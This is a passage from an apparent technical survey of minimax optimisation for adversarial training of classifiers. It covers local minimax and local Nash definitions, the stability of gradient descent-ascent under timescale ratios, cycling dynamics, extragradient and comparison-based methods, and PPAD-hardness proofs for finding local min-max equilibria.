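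Evtushenko's 1974 definition accepts a pair if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood. Jin and colleagues object that this is not a local property. In the game y² − 2xy, the pair (0, 1) qualifies if the neighbourhood is the whole square, but not if it is the upper half, which excludes the attack y = −1. Requiring h(δ) → 0 removes this dependence on distant payoffs.

### Refinements

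Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff proposed a closely related idea, the differential Stackelberg equilibrium, at about the same time as Jin and colleagues. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the attacker's best reply r(x) solves ∇ᵧf(x, r(x)) = 0 near x*, and the defender minimises f(x, r(x)), a smooth function of x alone, so ordinary calculus applies. This requires r(x) to be well defined and f(x, r(x)) to be differentiable, which normally means assuming B ≺ 0. Under that assumption, the concept coincides with strict local minimax.

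The payoff

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy

shows what the assumption excludes. At x = 0 every attack gives the payoff 0, so B = 0, there is no unique best reply, and the Schur complement would require dividing by zero. The origin is nevertheless a local minimax point. If the attacker can move by up to ε, it goes as far as it can in the direction of x and obtains −x² + 2ε|x|, which is not negative as long as |x| ≤ 2ε. A response radius of δ/2 is enough. Here g_ε has a V-shaped minimum, with a slope of 2ε on either side, and Zhang and colleagues prove that upward slopes of this kind are sufficient without any condition on curvature.

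Attacker networks can easily have a singular Hessian. In the earlier two-weight network w₁w₂, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so the payoff is flat along a curve of weights. This flatness is harmless because it persists whatever the defender does. In −x² + 2xy, however, the defender's move makes the payoff slope along the flat direction, which the attacker can exploit.

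For quadratic payoffs without constraints, Zhang and colleagues give a complete test for local minimax points. The pair must be stationary, and B must have no upward curvature. The Schur complement, computed without the flat directions of B, must also be positive semidefinite for defender moves that leave those directions flat. The same theorem shows that every local minimax point of such a game is also a global minimax point. Quadratic examples are therefore useful for explaining curvature, but they cannot show a local minimax point that fails against a distant attack.

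#### Uniformly local minimax points

Zhang and colleagues also asked how local Nash equilibria differ from other local minimax points. In the ball form of the local minimax definition, the neighbourhood in which the defender cannot gain may depend on ε. For −x² + 5xy − y², an attacker limited to a reply of size ε can prevent the defender from gaining by moves of up to about 4.79ε, so the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point as ε goes to zero.

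A uniformly local minimax point is one where a single neighbourhood of x* works for every radius in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues prove that these points are exactly the local Nash equilibria if the payoff is upper semicontinuous in y, as every continuous payoff is. As ε goes to zero, g_ε(x) approaches f(x, y*), the payoff when the attacker stays at y*. Because the neighbourhood stays fixed, the defender cannot do better than x* within it even when the attacker cannot move.

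#### Calm local minimax points

The general definition puts no limit on how far the attacker has to move relative to the defender. Ma and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ = −(x − y³)².

When the defender moves to x, the attacker can restore the payoff to 0 only by choosing the cube root of x. The attacker must answer a move of 0.001 with 0.1, which is 100 times as large, and a move of 0.000001 with 0.01, which is 10,000 times as large. The origin is a local minimax point because the reply still shrinks to zero with the defender's move, but no fixed multiple of that move is large enough to cover every reply.

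Ma and colleagues call a local minimax point calm if h(δ) ≤ κδ for some constant κ. They introduced this condition because tests based on second derivatives can fail without it. If the defender's and attacker's moves are both of order δ, terms above second order are negligible compared with δ². But if the attacker's move y is of order δ^(1/3), a y⁶ term is of order δ², and a second-order approximation omits it.

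At a calm local minimax point of a smooth game without constraints, every defender move u has some reply v for which

uᵀAu + 2uᵀCv + vᵀBv ≥ 0.

This condition doesn't require B to be invertible. For −x² + 2xy, the left side is −2u² + 4uv, and v = u satisfies the inequality. For the cube-root example, the left side is −2u² for every reply, which confirms that the origin is not calm. If B ≺ 0, every local minimax point is calm. Local Nash equilibria are always calm because the maximizing player doesn't need to reply.

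### Pixel budgets

When an attack uses its whole pixel budget, stationarity only requires that neither player has a favourable slope in a permitted direction. For convex permitted sets, Zhang and colleagues write this condition as

∇ₓf(x*, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 ≥ ∇ᵧf(x*, y*)·(y − y*)

for all permitted x and y. Ma and colleagues extend the curvature conditions to constrained problems, including some with nonconvex permitted sets. Curvature then matters only along permitted directions in which the slope is zero, because a nonzero slope outweighs it over short distances.

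A limit on the attacker's budget can prevent it from responding to the defender. Suppose the payoff is −x² + 5xy + 3y, with y limited to the range from −1 to 0. At the origin, the attacker would gain by increasing y, but y is already at its upper limit. A small move by the defender changes the attacker's slope from 3 to 3 + 5x, which is still positive, so the attack stays at 0. The defender's move therefore lowers the payoff by x², and the origin is not a local minimax point despite the strong interaction term 5xy.

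The same reasoning applies to each pixel of an image. If a pixel is at its limit and the loss would still rise beyond it, a small enough change in the weights leaves the pixel where it is, so only the remaining pixels can contribute to the reply. If every pixel is at its limit in this way, the definitions of local minimax and local Nash coincide. In the training procedure of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of size 2 can move most starting values to the limit of 8, so it is at least plausible that many pixels are at their limits in this way.

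An attack at the limit of its allowed range can still respond to the defender if the slope of the loss with respect to the attack is zero there. Ma and colleagues give an example from fair classification, in which the attacker chooses how to weight the losses of two categories. The losses are −x³ + x and −x³, and y, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first. The two losses are equal at x = 0 and y = 0. If all the weight stayed on the second category, the defender would gain by increasing x. But this makes the first loss exceed the second by x, so the attacker can cancel the gain by shifting a small weight to the first category. The pair (0, 0) is therefore a calm local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

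### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs the larger of its input and zero, so its slope jumps when the input crosses zero. Between these jumps, the scores of a ReLU classifier are linear in the pixels if its normalisation statistics are fixed. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss there is convex in the pixels. The attacker's Hessian B therefore cannot be negative definite, and a pixel attack on such a classifier cannot meet the usual sufficient condition for a strict local minimax point, B ≺ 0.

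A convex function can have a local maximum away from the edges of its domain only where it is constant. Between kinks, the loss of a ReLU classifier is convex in the input, so the locally best attacks must lie at the edge of the pixel budget, at a kink, or on a flat patch. Definitions and tests that assume smooth, curved maxima cover none of these cases and are better suited to networks with smooth activations.

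According to Ma and colleagues, Jiang and Chen derived conditions for nonsmooth payoffs with convex permitted sets. Ma and colleagues then dropped the convexity requirement. These conditions use directional slopes, which can exist at a kink where the gradient does not. At a calm local minimax point, under mild continuity assumptions, the attacker can match every permitted direction for the defender with a direction that keeps the payoff from falling, to first order, when both move together.

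A small example shows why the joint direction matters:

f(x, y) = |x| + |y| − 2|x − y|.

A small ReLU network can compute this payoff, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). At x = 0 the payoff is −|y|, so the best attack is y = 0. If the attacker stays at y = 0 when the defender moves, the payoff is −|x|, which falls with slope 1 in both directions. But if the attacker replies with y = x, the payoff rises to 2|x|. The origin is a calm local minimax point, and a reply one third as large as the defender's move is enough to prevent the defender from gaining.

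Checking each player's slope separately would wrongly reject this point. That check is valid in a smooth game because the defender's slope changes only slightly after a small reply, but here the slope jumps. Ma and colleagues recover the separate conditions only if the joint slope is the sum of the two players' own slopes, which is not the case at this kink.

### Which definition suits adversarial training

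Jin and colleagues argue for local minimax because the definition should reflect the order of play in adversarial training, where the attacker moves second. In the example −x² + 5xy − y², the origin fails the local Nash condition because the defender can lower the loss by changing x while the attack stays fixed at y = 0. But if the attacker can respond with any y, the worst-case loss is φ(x) = 5.25x². Any move away from x = 0 increases this loss, so a developer who cares about it should keep x = 0.

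One argument for local Nash equilibria is that they don't depend on the attacker responding promptly. The defender's update holds the attack fixed, and Wen and colleagues freeze their attacker for many updates in a row. During that time, a defender at a local minimax point that is not a local Nash equilibrium may be able to lower its training loss by moving away. A local Nash equilibrium is also easier to check, since a developer can save the attack y* and search for a better defender nearby without running the attacker again. Several research groups have treated it as the target, and Jin and colleagues cite two algorithms, by Adolphs and colleagues and by Mazumdar and colleagues, whose stable points are exactly the local Nash equilibria.

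The order of play is less clear when the attacker and defender update from the same batch, as in Liu and colleagues' work. For games without a fixed order, Zhang and colleagues propose local robust points, where each player guards against small changes by the other. These include all local minimax points and some other pairs. But once the network is released, the defender has moved first, whatever the order of the training updates.

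Local minimax is therefore the better definition of the goal, and local Nash is a stronger property that some solutions also have. Requiring local Nash would rule out good defenders because they don't exploit an attack that would change as soon as they did. In practice, local minimax requires the attacker to respond fast enough that the defender does worse by deviating. The constant κ in the definition of a calm point indicates how far the attacker may have to move for each unit the defender moves, and this affects which points are stable under training.

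The choice between the local Nash and local minimax definitions may make no difference for pixel attacks at the budget limit. The main limitation of both definitions is that they require y* to be the best attack only within a small neighbourhood, so a local Nash equilibrium gives the defender no more protection against a distant attack than any other local minimax point.

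## Where gradient training settles

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest mathematical model of attacker-defender training. Jin and colleagues write one round as

x_{t+1} = x_t − (η/γ) ∇ₓf(x_t, y_t)

y_{t+1} = y_t + η ∇ᵧf(x_t, y_t).

In GDA, both players update at the same time. The attacker's step size η is γ times the defender's, where γ is the timescale ratio. When η is small, GDA with γ = 7 has nearly the same effect as taking seven attacker steps for every defender step, all with the same step size. A large γ therefore corresponds to a thorough attack search between defender updates.

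GDA can come to rest only at a stationary point, but many stationary points repel it. Near a stationary point the gradients are approximately linear, so each round multiplies the players' deviation from it by the matrix I + ηJ. The Jacobian J has the rows (−A/γ, −C/γ) and (Cᵀ, B), where A and B are the defender's and attacker's Hessians and C is the interaction term. If λ is an eigenvalue of J, the deviation along its eigenvector changes by a factor of 1 + ηλ per round, and

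|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re(λ) + η²|λ|².

A deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks only if Re(λ) is negative and the step size η is below −2Re(λ)/|λ|². A stationary point is linearly stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and GDA then converges to it from nearby when η is small enough. In the continuous-time limit of very small steps, only the signs of the real parts determine stability. An imaginary part makes the players circle the point. Jin and colleagues cite a theorem by Daskalakis and Panageas that GDA with small steps and a random start almost never converges to a point where some deviation grows.

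### Two small games

In the game f(x, y) = xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. GDA fails anyway. With equal step sizes, one round takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² every round. With η = 0.1, it grows by 1% per round, and after 1,000 rounds the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as they started. The eigenvalues are ±i/√γ, which have zero real part for every γ, so unequal step sizes slow the spiral but don't stop it.

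The game −x² + 5xy − y² has a strict local minimax point at the origin that is not a local Nash equilibrium. At the origin, J has rows (2/γ, −5/γ) and (5, −2), with trace 2/γ − 2 and determinant 21/γ. Both eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix have negative real parts exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. The determinant here is always positive, so the flow is stable only when the trace is negative, which requires γ to exceed 1. The defender's own curvature drives x away from 0 at rate 2/γ, and the attacker's curvature pulls y back at rate 2, so the attacker must move faster than the defender. With equal steps, GDA spirals away from the origin, even though a developer would want to reach it.

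The permitted step size η also depends on γ. In this game, η must stay below 2(γ − 1)/21 for γ up to about 23. That limit is 0.095 at γ = 2 but only 0.0095 at γ = 1.1. A very large γ slows the defender. With η = 0.5, the distance to the origin eventually shrinks by nearly half per round at γ = 23, but by only about 0.5% per round at γ = 1,000.

### What a large timescale ratio achieves

As γ grows, the eigenvalues of J separate into two groups. One group approaches the eigenvalues of B, which describe how the attack returns to its local maximum while the defender barely moves. The other approaches −1/γ times the eigenvalues of the Schur complement A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ, which is the curvature of the defender's loss once the attacker responds. These values are all negative exactly when B ≺ 0 and the Schur complement is positive definite, which is the definition of a strict local minimax point. In the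 game above, they are −2 and −10.5/γ.

Jin and colleagues prove that every strict local minimax point is stable under GDA once γ is large enough. Conversely, a point that is stable for arbitrarily large γ is either a strict local minimax point or a stationary point where B is singular.

No single finite γ works for all games. Consider

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + cxy − (b/2)y²,

with a and b positive and c² > ab. The origin is a strict local minimax point, but the trace of J is a/γ − b, so GDA is stable there only if γ > a/b. Whatever ratio a developer fixes in advance, a game with a larger a/b defeats it. Strict local Nash equilibria don't have this problem. If u and v are the two players' deviations, the interaction terms cancel in the rate of change of γ|u|² + |v|², which falls at rate 2uᵀAu − 2vᵀBv for every γ.

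A finite γ can also make the wrong points stable. At the origin of 2x² + 5xy + y²/2, the trace is 1 − 4/γ and the determinant is 21/γ, so GDA converges there for any γ below 4. With x at 0, however, the payoff is y²/2, so y = 0 is the attacker's worst choice. If the attacker moves away from it, the defender responds so quickly that the payoff falls. The origin is optimal for the game in which the attacker commits first, so with a slow attacker, training can converge to the solution of the reversed game.

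Fiez and Ratliff (2020) show in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that the ratio need not be infinite. If B and the Schur complement are both nonsingular at a stationary point, the point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold γ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. They also prove that any other stationary point that is stable at γ = 1 becomes unstable above some finite ratio. In one of their examples, which has four variables, the origin is optimal in neither order of play but is still stable at γ = 1. It becomes unstable above γ = 2.

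Fiez and Ratliff compute the exact threshold γ* as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from A, B and C, or zero if there is none. But the matrix has as many rows as the product of the two players' dimensions. For a classifier with 10 million weights and an attack on a single CIFAR10 image (3,072 numbers), the matrix has about 30 billion rows. The calculation also requires the stationary point itself, which is what training is supposed to find. If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, the largest of their thresholds works for all of them, but in practice a developer has to choose γ by trial.

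Letting γ grow during training would avoid having to choose a fixed value, but Fiez and Ratliff warn that such schedules behave poorly in practice, because the fast player reaches its equilibrium too quickly and progress stalls. They also guarantee convergence only if GDA starts close enough to the point, and they note that this neighbourhood could be arbitrarily small.

### Cycles with no stationary point

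When one network minimises a fixed loss with small enough gradient steps, the loss keeps falling, so training can't return to where it was. With two players no such quantity needs to fall, because the attacker raises what the defender lowers. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that training can then approach a set that contains no stationary point at all. One of their examples is

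f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is small and positive. The only stationary point is the origin, where the attack is at a local minimum, so the game has no local minimax point. Under the equal-step flow, x² + y² changes at rate 2ε(y² − y⁴), which is positive near the origin and mostly negative far from it. Averaged around a circle of radius r, y² is r²/2 and y⁴ is 3r⁴/8, so growth and decay balance at r² = 4/3. Training drifts towards a loop near this circle from both sides.

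On the loop, the payoff swings between about −0.67 and 0.67 and averages close to zero. With a step size of 0.01, one turn takes about 630 rounds, so a loss curve smoothed over a few thousand rounds would look flat. But for ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss φ(x) varies between 0.0025, when x passes through 0, and 4.3, when x is furthest from 0. The best defender in this game is x = 0, which training passes twice per turn without stopping.

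The loop persists at every ratio γ because y follows the van der Pol equation, a classical oscillator model with a single attracting cycle. But as γ grows, the defender's swing shrinks, at first in proportion to 1/√γ. At γ = 100, the highest worst-case loss on the loop is about 0.22 instead of 4.3. So training against a fast attacker can keep the defender near a good solution even when the pair never settles.

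Their other example is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + q(x) − q(y), with q(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The game has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.4), surrounded by a loop that repels training. Runs that start outside this loop move to a second, attracting loop and are very unlikely to find the stationary point. The point is not a local minimax point, although Hsieh and colleagues describe it as desirable. The payoff's curvature in y there is about +0.37, so the attacker could gain by a small move in either direction. The point is stable because the defender's curvature is stronger, at 0.46, and GDA would leave it for any γ above about 1.25.

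Methods other than plain GDA can also get caught in these traps. Hsieh and colleagues prove that several methods converge to an attracting loop with probability as close to 1 as desired, if they start near it and use small, decreasing steps. The proof covers noisy gradients, alternating updates, and extragradient, a method that takes a trial step and then moves from the original point using the gradients found there. Extragradient solves the game xy, where each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴, but adding the small extra term in y is enough to trap it. Hsieh and colleagues consider it an open question whether such loops occur in large training runs.

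A training curve that levels off is therefore no evidence of a local minimax point. A developer would at least have to check that both gradients are close to zero on the full training set and that small changes to the attack don't raise the loss.

### Can a method converge only to local minimax points?

GDA with a suitable γ converges locally to strict local minimax points, but these require B ≺ 0. Attacker networks with redundant weights have a singular B, and then GDA can move away from a local minimax point or converge to a point that isn't one. The origin of −x² + 2xy is a local minimax point, but the trace of J there is 2/γ, so GDA moves away for every γ. At the origin of x²/2 + xy + y⁴, the trace is −1/γ and the determinant is 1/γ, so GDA converges there for every γ, although y = 0 is the attacker's worst choice. The theorem of Jin and colleagues excludes degenerate points of this kind.

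*Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) posed the general question as an open problem. A first-order method may use payoffs and gradients but not second derivatives. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent from a random start avoids saddle points and finds local minima under mild conditions. No one knew of a method with the corresponding property for minimax problems.

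The closest candidate was extragradient with a large timescale ratio γ. In *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, Chae, Kim and Kim (2024) prove that it converges to points satisfying a second-order necessary condition, without assuming that B is nonsingular. The result still excludes some local minimax points. The theorem covers step sizes η below 1/L, where L bounds the size of the full Hessian. For −x² + 2xy, 1/L is about 0.31, but at a large γ extragradient approaches the origin only if η exceeds 0.5. For −0.1x² + 2xy, any η between about 0.05 and 0.48 works. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that extragradient methods need two different step sizes to reach local minimax points in general, and that one of them can't be arbitrarily small.

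The method also accepts points that it should reject. For example, the origin of x²/2 + xy + y⁴ satisfies the second-order condition because y⁴ has no curvature at 0, and both extragradient and GDA converge there. The attacker would gain by moving away from the origin, but gradients and curvature at a single point aren't enough to detect this.

Chae and colleagues also suggested that the definition might be wrong. If the attacker in −x² + 2xy can only choose y between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is −x² + 2|x|. This is 0 at x = 0 but negative when |x| > 2, so the local minimax point at 0 is not a global one. They proposed restricting the attacker's small replies to directions in which B has curvature, which would exclude the origin. But their objection depends on limiting the attacker's range while letting the defender move far. Without the limit on y, the worst-case loss is infinite everywhere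 except at x = 0, so the origin is globally optimal.

### Gradient steps plus comparisons

*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) partly answers the open problem. Its method adds a direct test of whether a nearby attack is better. Each round works as follows.

1. Move the defender a small step down the gradient.
2. Move the attack y up the gradient, with an added pull towards a slowly moving copy of earlier attacks. The pull damps the rotation that makes GDA fail on xy.
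3. Draw a random attack within a fixed radius of the new y, and compare the two payoffs against the new defender.
4. Switch to the random attack if it is better by more than a margin. The margin shrinks as the gradients and the distance between y and its slow copy shrink.

If the attack is not a local maximum, some nearby attacks keep an advantage over it, and the margin eventually shrinks below that advantage. Near a genuine solution, the possible gains are smaller than the margin, so the method stays where it is. Hu and Simchi-Levi tested this on the game xy. With the margin set to zero, the method accepted a median of about 1,000 random attacks in 2,000 rounds and never settled, while with the adaptive margin it accepted none and converged.

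The right search radius and timescale ratio depend on the unknown solution, so the full algorithm works in trials. It abandons a trial when the players move further in one round than a shrinking limit. The next trial halves the search radius and quadruples the timescale ratio. After a certain number of failures, the algorithm starts from random points throughout the space and also draws the radius and ratio at random.

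Hu and Simchi-Levi prove two theorems about calm local minimax points, where the attacker's reply never has to exceed a fixed multiple of the defender's move. Both assume that the payoff has continuous second derivatives and a known bound L on its Hessian. First, the method converges to any such point from nearby if the full Hessian is nonsingular there. B may be singular, so this result covers −x² + 2xy. Second, if the Hessian is nonsingular at every stationary point and at least one calm local minimax point exists, the method converges with probability 1 to a calm local minimax point from any start that is not stationary.

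Hu and Simchi-Levi ran the new method 30 times, with fixed settings and no restarts, on a game that resembles x²/2 + xy + 50y⁴ near the origin. The method left the origin and approached a calm local minimax point. Two extragradient methods approached the origin instead, as did the new method without its comparisons. This is clear evidence that the comparisons make the method leave the origin, but the test games have only two to four variables.

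The assumptions exclude ordinary neural networks, because redundant weights make stationary points lie along curves, where the full Hessian is singular. The theorems also don't cover ReLU networks, which have kinks, or attackers limited by a pixel budget. The algorithm has no bound on its running time. Its global guarantee relies on a random restart landing close enough to a solution, and the chance of that generally falls exponentially with the number of variables. The cases of degenerate points and of local minimax points that aren't calm remain open.

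### Convergence to stationary points

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, published in September 2026, aim for less and obtain a rate. They look only for a pair at which both gradients are nearly zero. Their method avoids cycles by turning the game into the minimisation of a single function,

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + ρG(x, y).

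Here G is the most the attacker can gain by moving from y, after subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved. The penalty is steep enough to make this maximization concave, so gradient ascent solves it quickly. G is zero exactly when the attacker's gradient is zero. Gradient descent on P then updates both x and y, and P decreases until its gradient is small.

Under conditions that include a bounded search region and a sufficiently large ρ, a near-stationary point of P is also near-stationary for the game. Reducing the two gradients to size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. One sufficient condition is that B is nonsingular wherever the attacker's gradient is zero. The eigenvalues of B may have either sign, so the attack can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle.

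A drawback of this generality is that a point can satisfy the convergence target even though its payoff is almost no guide to worst-case loss. Dong and colleagues give a regression example in which an attacker changes the label. The payoff at their stationary point is 0, but the best attack on the same defender achieves 12.5.

In experiments on two quadratic games, the method converged, while gradient descent and three versions of GDA diverged. Each game's only stationary point is a saddle for the attacker, who could raise the payoff by moving in some directions. Neither game has a local minimax point, so GDA didn't miss one, and reaching the stationary point is a success only by the weaker standard.

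### From the theorems to training runs

Training runs use noisy gradients, because each update uses only a small batch of images or a sample of replies. Fiez and Ratliff prove that GDA with a large enough γ still converges locally to a strict local minimax point if the errors average out and have limited variance, and if the steps shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. With constant steps, the noise keeps moving the players even near a stable point.

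Noise is a greater problem for comparisons, and Hu and Simchi-Levi leave it to future work. If two attackers each succeed on about half their attempts against a chat model, detecting a difference of one percentage point in their success rates at two standard errors takes about 20,000 independent replies per attacker. The method makes such a comparison every round.

Adaptive optimisers change γ during training. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If the attacker's gradients shrink faster than the defender's, the effective ratio rises, whatever learning rates the developer set. In experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, Adam and similar methods failed on both cycling examples. Some versions tended towards solutions of the reversed game, in which the attacker commits first. The stability analysis also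 does not cover PGD's signed steps, because their size stays the same however small the gradient becomes.

Alternating single updates helps a little. In the game xy, if the attacker responds to the defender's new position instead of the old one, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium indefinitely instead of spiralling outwards.

Long blocks of updates, like those in the chat-model methods that freeze one player while training the other, can destabilize training. This can happen with the earlier function −x² + 5xy − y², even if the attacker finds its exact best reply before each defender block. With a defender step size of 0.01, a block of 16 updates leaves x slightly closer to the origin than before. A block of 17 leaves it further away, and repeated blocks keep increasing the distance. The defender moves too far because the attack stays fixed during the block,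 and the attacker can reply only after the block ends.

With early stopping, the released network may not be near any limit. Most of these theorems describe training that continues forever, but developers stop when the budget runs out or keep the checkpoint that scores best on a validation test. In the first cycling game with ε = 0.01, stopping when x passes through 0 gives a worst-case loss of 0.0025, and stopping a quarter-turn later gives 4.3. The training payoff is within 0.003 of zero at both moments, so developers need to run a new attack search against each checkpoint to choose between them.

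## How hard these points are to compute

The methods in the previous section have to start near a solution, need extra conditions on the payoff, or have no bound on their running time. Complexity theory explains why no one has a fast method that works for every smooth payoff. Its results separate three tasks:

- finding a global Nash equilibrium or global minimax point, which is NP-hard
- finding an approximate local min-max equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard
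- finding an approximate local minimum of one function, which gradient descent does quickly.

An algorithm counts as fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Here the size includes d, the number of variables, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. P is the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is in P.

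### Global solutions

Finding a global minimax point is hard even if the attacker has no influence. The payoff is then a function of x alone, and minimising such a function globally is NP-hard. For Nash equilibria, even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, as Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) show in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. Their basic example is (x − y)², where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The defender gains by matching the attacker and the attacker gains by moving away, so there is no equilibrium. From a logical formula with clauses such as "a or b or not c", they build the payoff

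f = Σ P_j(x)(w_j − z_j)²,

with one term per clause. The defender chooses x and w, and the attacker chooses z. Each number in x stands for a logical variable, and P_j(x) is 0 when x satisfies clause j. If some x satisfies the whole formula, the payoff is 0 whatever the attacker does, and the pair is an equilibrium. If no x does, at least one matching game always remains active and rules out an equilibrium. A test for equilibria would therefore also decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The result holds even if the definition ignores gains of up to 1/384.

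### A tolerance and a radius

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis therefore study a weaker target. A pair (x*, y*) is an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if

f(x*, y*) < f(x, y*) + ε for every permitted x within δ of x*, and

f(x*, y*) > f(x*, y) − ε for every permitted y within δ of y*.

At an approximate local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain ε or more by moving alone a distance of up to δ.

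Whether such a pair must exist depends on how δ compares with ε, the payoff's steepest slope (G), and the fastest rate at which the payoff's gradient changes (L).

- If δ is below ε/G, a move of length δ changes the payoff by less than ε, so every pair qualifies.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), a move of length δ from a stationary point changes the payoff by at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε. Every stationary point therefore qualifies.
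- If δ is comparable to the width of the permitted set, the definition describes an approximate global Nash equilibrium. There may be none, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

The sine game from earlier shows all three cases. Let ε be 0.01. Neither player's slope in sin(x + y) exceeds 1, so every pair qualifies when δ is below 0.01. The pair (0, π/2) qualifies until δ reaches about 0.14, because the defender can lower the payoff by only 1 − cos δ. For larger δ, no pair qualifies. The sine game has no exact local Nash equilibrium, but (0, π/2) qualifies in the middle range because the defender's gain from the curvature there is within the tolerance.

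The same tolerance also hides the attacker's curvature. In the game y² − 2xy, the pair (0, 0) qualifies whenever δ² is below ε, even though y = 0 is the attacker's worst response to x = 0. The target is therefore easier to meet than local minimax, so a proof that even these points are hard to find is more informative.

In the middle range, a solution must exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. One step of GDA, followed by a return to the nearest permitted point, is such a map, and any pair it leaves in place is stationary. The theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find such a pair.

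### The End-of-the-Line problem

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for problems in which a particular kind of argument guarantees a solution. The standard example is End-of-the-Line. NP-hardness is the wrong measure for problems that always have a solution, because there is no need to ask whether one exists.

Imagine 2ⁿ rooms, each with at most one entrance and at most one exit. One short program gives the room after any given room, and another gives the room before it. Room 0 has an exit but no entrance. Someone who starts there and keeps walking follows a line of rooms that never repeats, because no room has more than one entrance and room 0 has none. There are finitely many rooms, so the line must end. The task is to find its last room, or either end of any other line.

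Checking an answer takes only a few calls to the two programs. Walking to the end can take almost 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The programs' code may contain a shortcut, but no one knows a general way to find one.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line translates into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that is not zero-sum. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would solve all of PPAD, so PPAD would equal P. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) calls this unlikely, partly because of evidence from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points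 Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites proofs that base the hardness of PPAD on two lattice problems that cryptographers already assume are hard.

### The 2020 proof and its linked constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium in the middle range is PPAD-complete. But their hardness proof relies on a constraint that keeps each coordinate of one player's x very close to the same coordinate of the other player's y. Ordinary adversarial training has no such constraint, since the pixel budget doesn't depend on the network's weights.

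The purpose of the link is easiest to see in a simpler proof by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*. Let F assign a direction to every point, and let the payoff be

f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x).

The attacker's gradient is −F(x), and the defender's is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. While x and y nearly coincide, the extra term is negligible and both players move in the direction −F(x). They can stop only where no permitted move follows −F. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard even when F(z) = Dz + c for a matrix D and a vector c, a case called LinVI. Without the link between x and y, the two can move apart, and the extra term can create stationary points unrelated to F.

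Much of the difficulty comes from the joint constraint on the two players. The 2024 hardness proof works for payoffs that are quadratic in x and linear in y, which polynomial-time algorithms can handle when each player has its own constraints. The 2020 theorem therefore left open whether the problem behind ordinary training is hard.

### Hardness with separate constraints

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled this question by proving PPAD-hardness when both players can choose any numbers between 0 and 1, independently of each other.

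1. Translate an End-of-the-Line problem into a LinVI problem and a Pure-Circuit problem. A Pure-Circuit is a network of logic gates with feedback loops. A solution labels every node 0, 1 or undecided, consistently with the gates. One type of gate, NOR, must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1.
2. For every node, give each player a block of variables. The node counts as 1 if the two blocks are far apart, 0 if they are close, and undecided in between.
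3. For every node q, add a term s_q·H_q to the payoff. The factor s_q is the output that the gate should give for its current inputs, and H_q depends only on the blocks of q. If s_q is 0, this term drops out, and the blocks are close together at every stationary point. If s_q is 1, H_q has to keep them apart.
4. Cancel the side effects. Changing the blocks of q also affects the gates that q feeds, which adds an unwanted term to the gradient. The construction therefore gives each node n copies of its variables, with a different offset for each copy. The unwanted term grows no faster than log n, while the range of offsets grows in proportion to n, so some copies have an offset that almost cancels it.
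5. Hide the failures. By Brouwer's theorem, a suitable H_q always has some stationary point where the blocks coincide, which would give the node the wrong label. Bernasconi and Castiglioni choose H_q as the sum of (Dx + c)·(x − y) over the copies. If the blocks coincide when they should be apart, x is then a solution to the LinVI problem.

Every approximate stationary point thus contains either a correct labelling of the circuit or a solution to LinVI. Either one can be converted into an end of the line, so a fast algorithm for finding stationary points would solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

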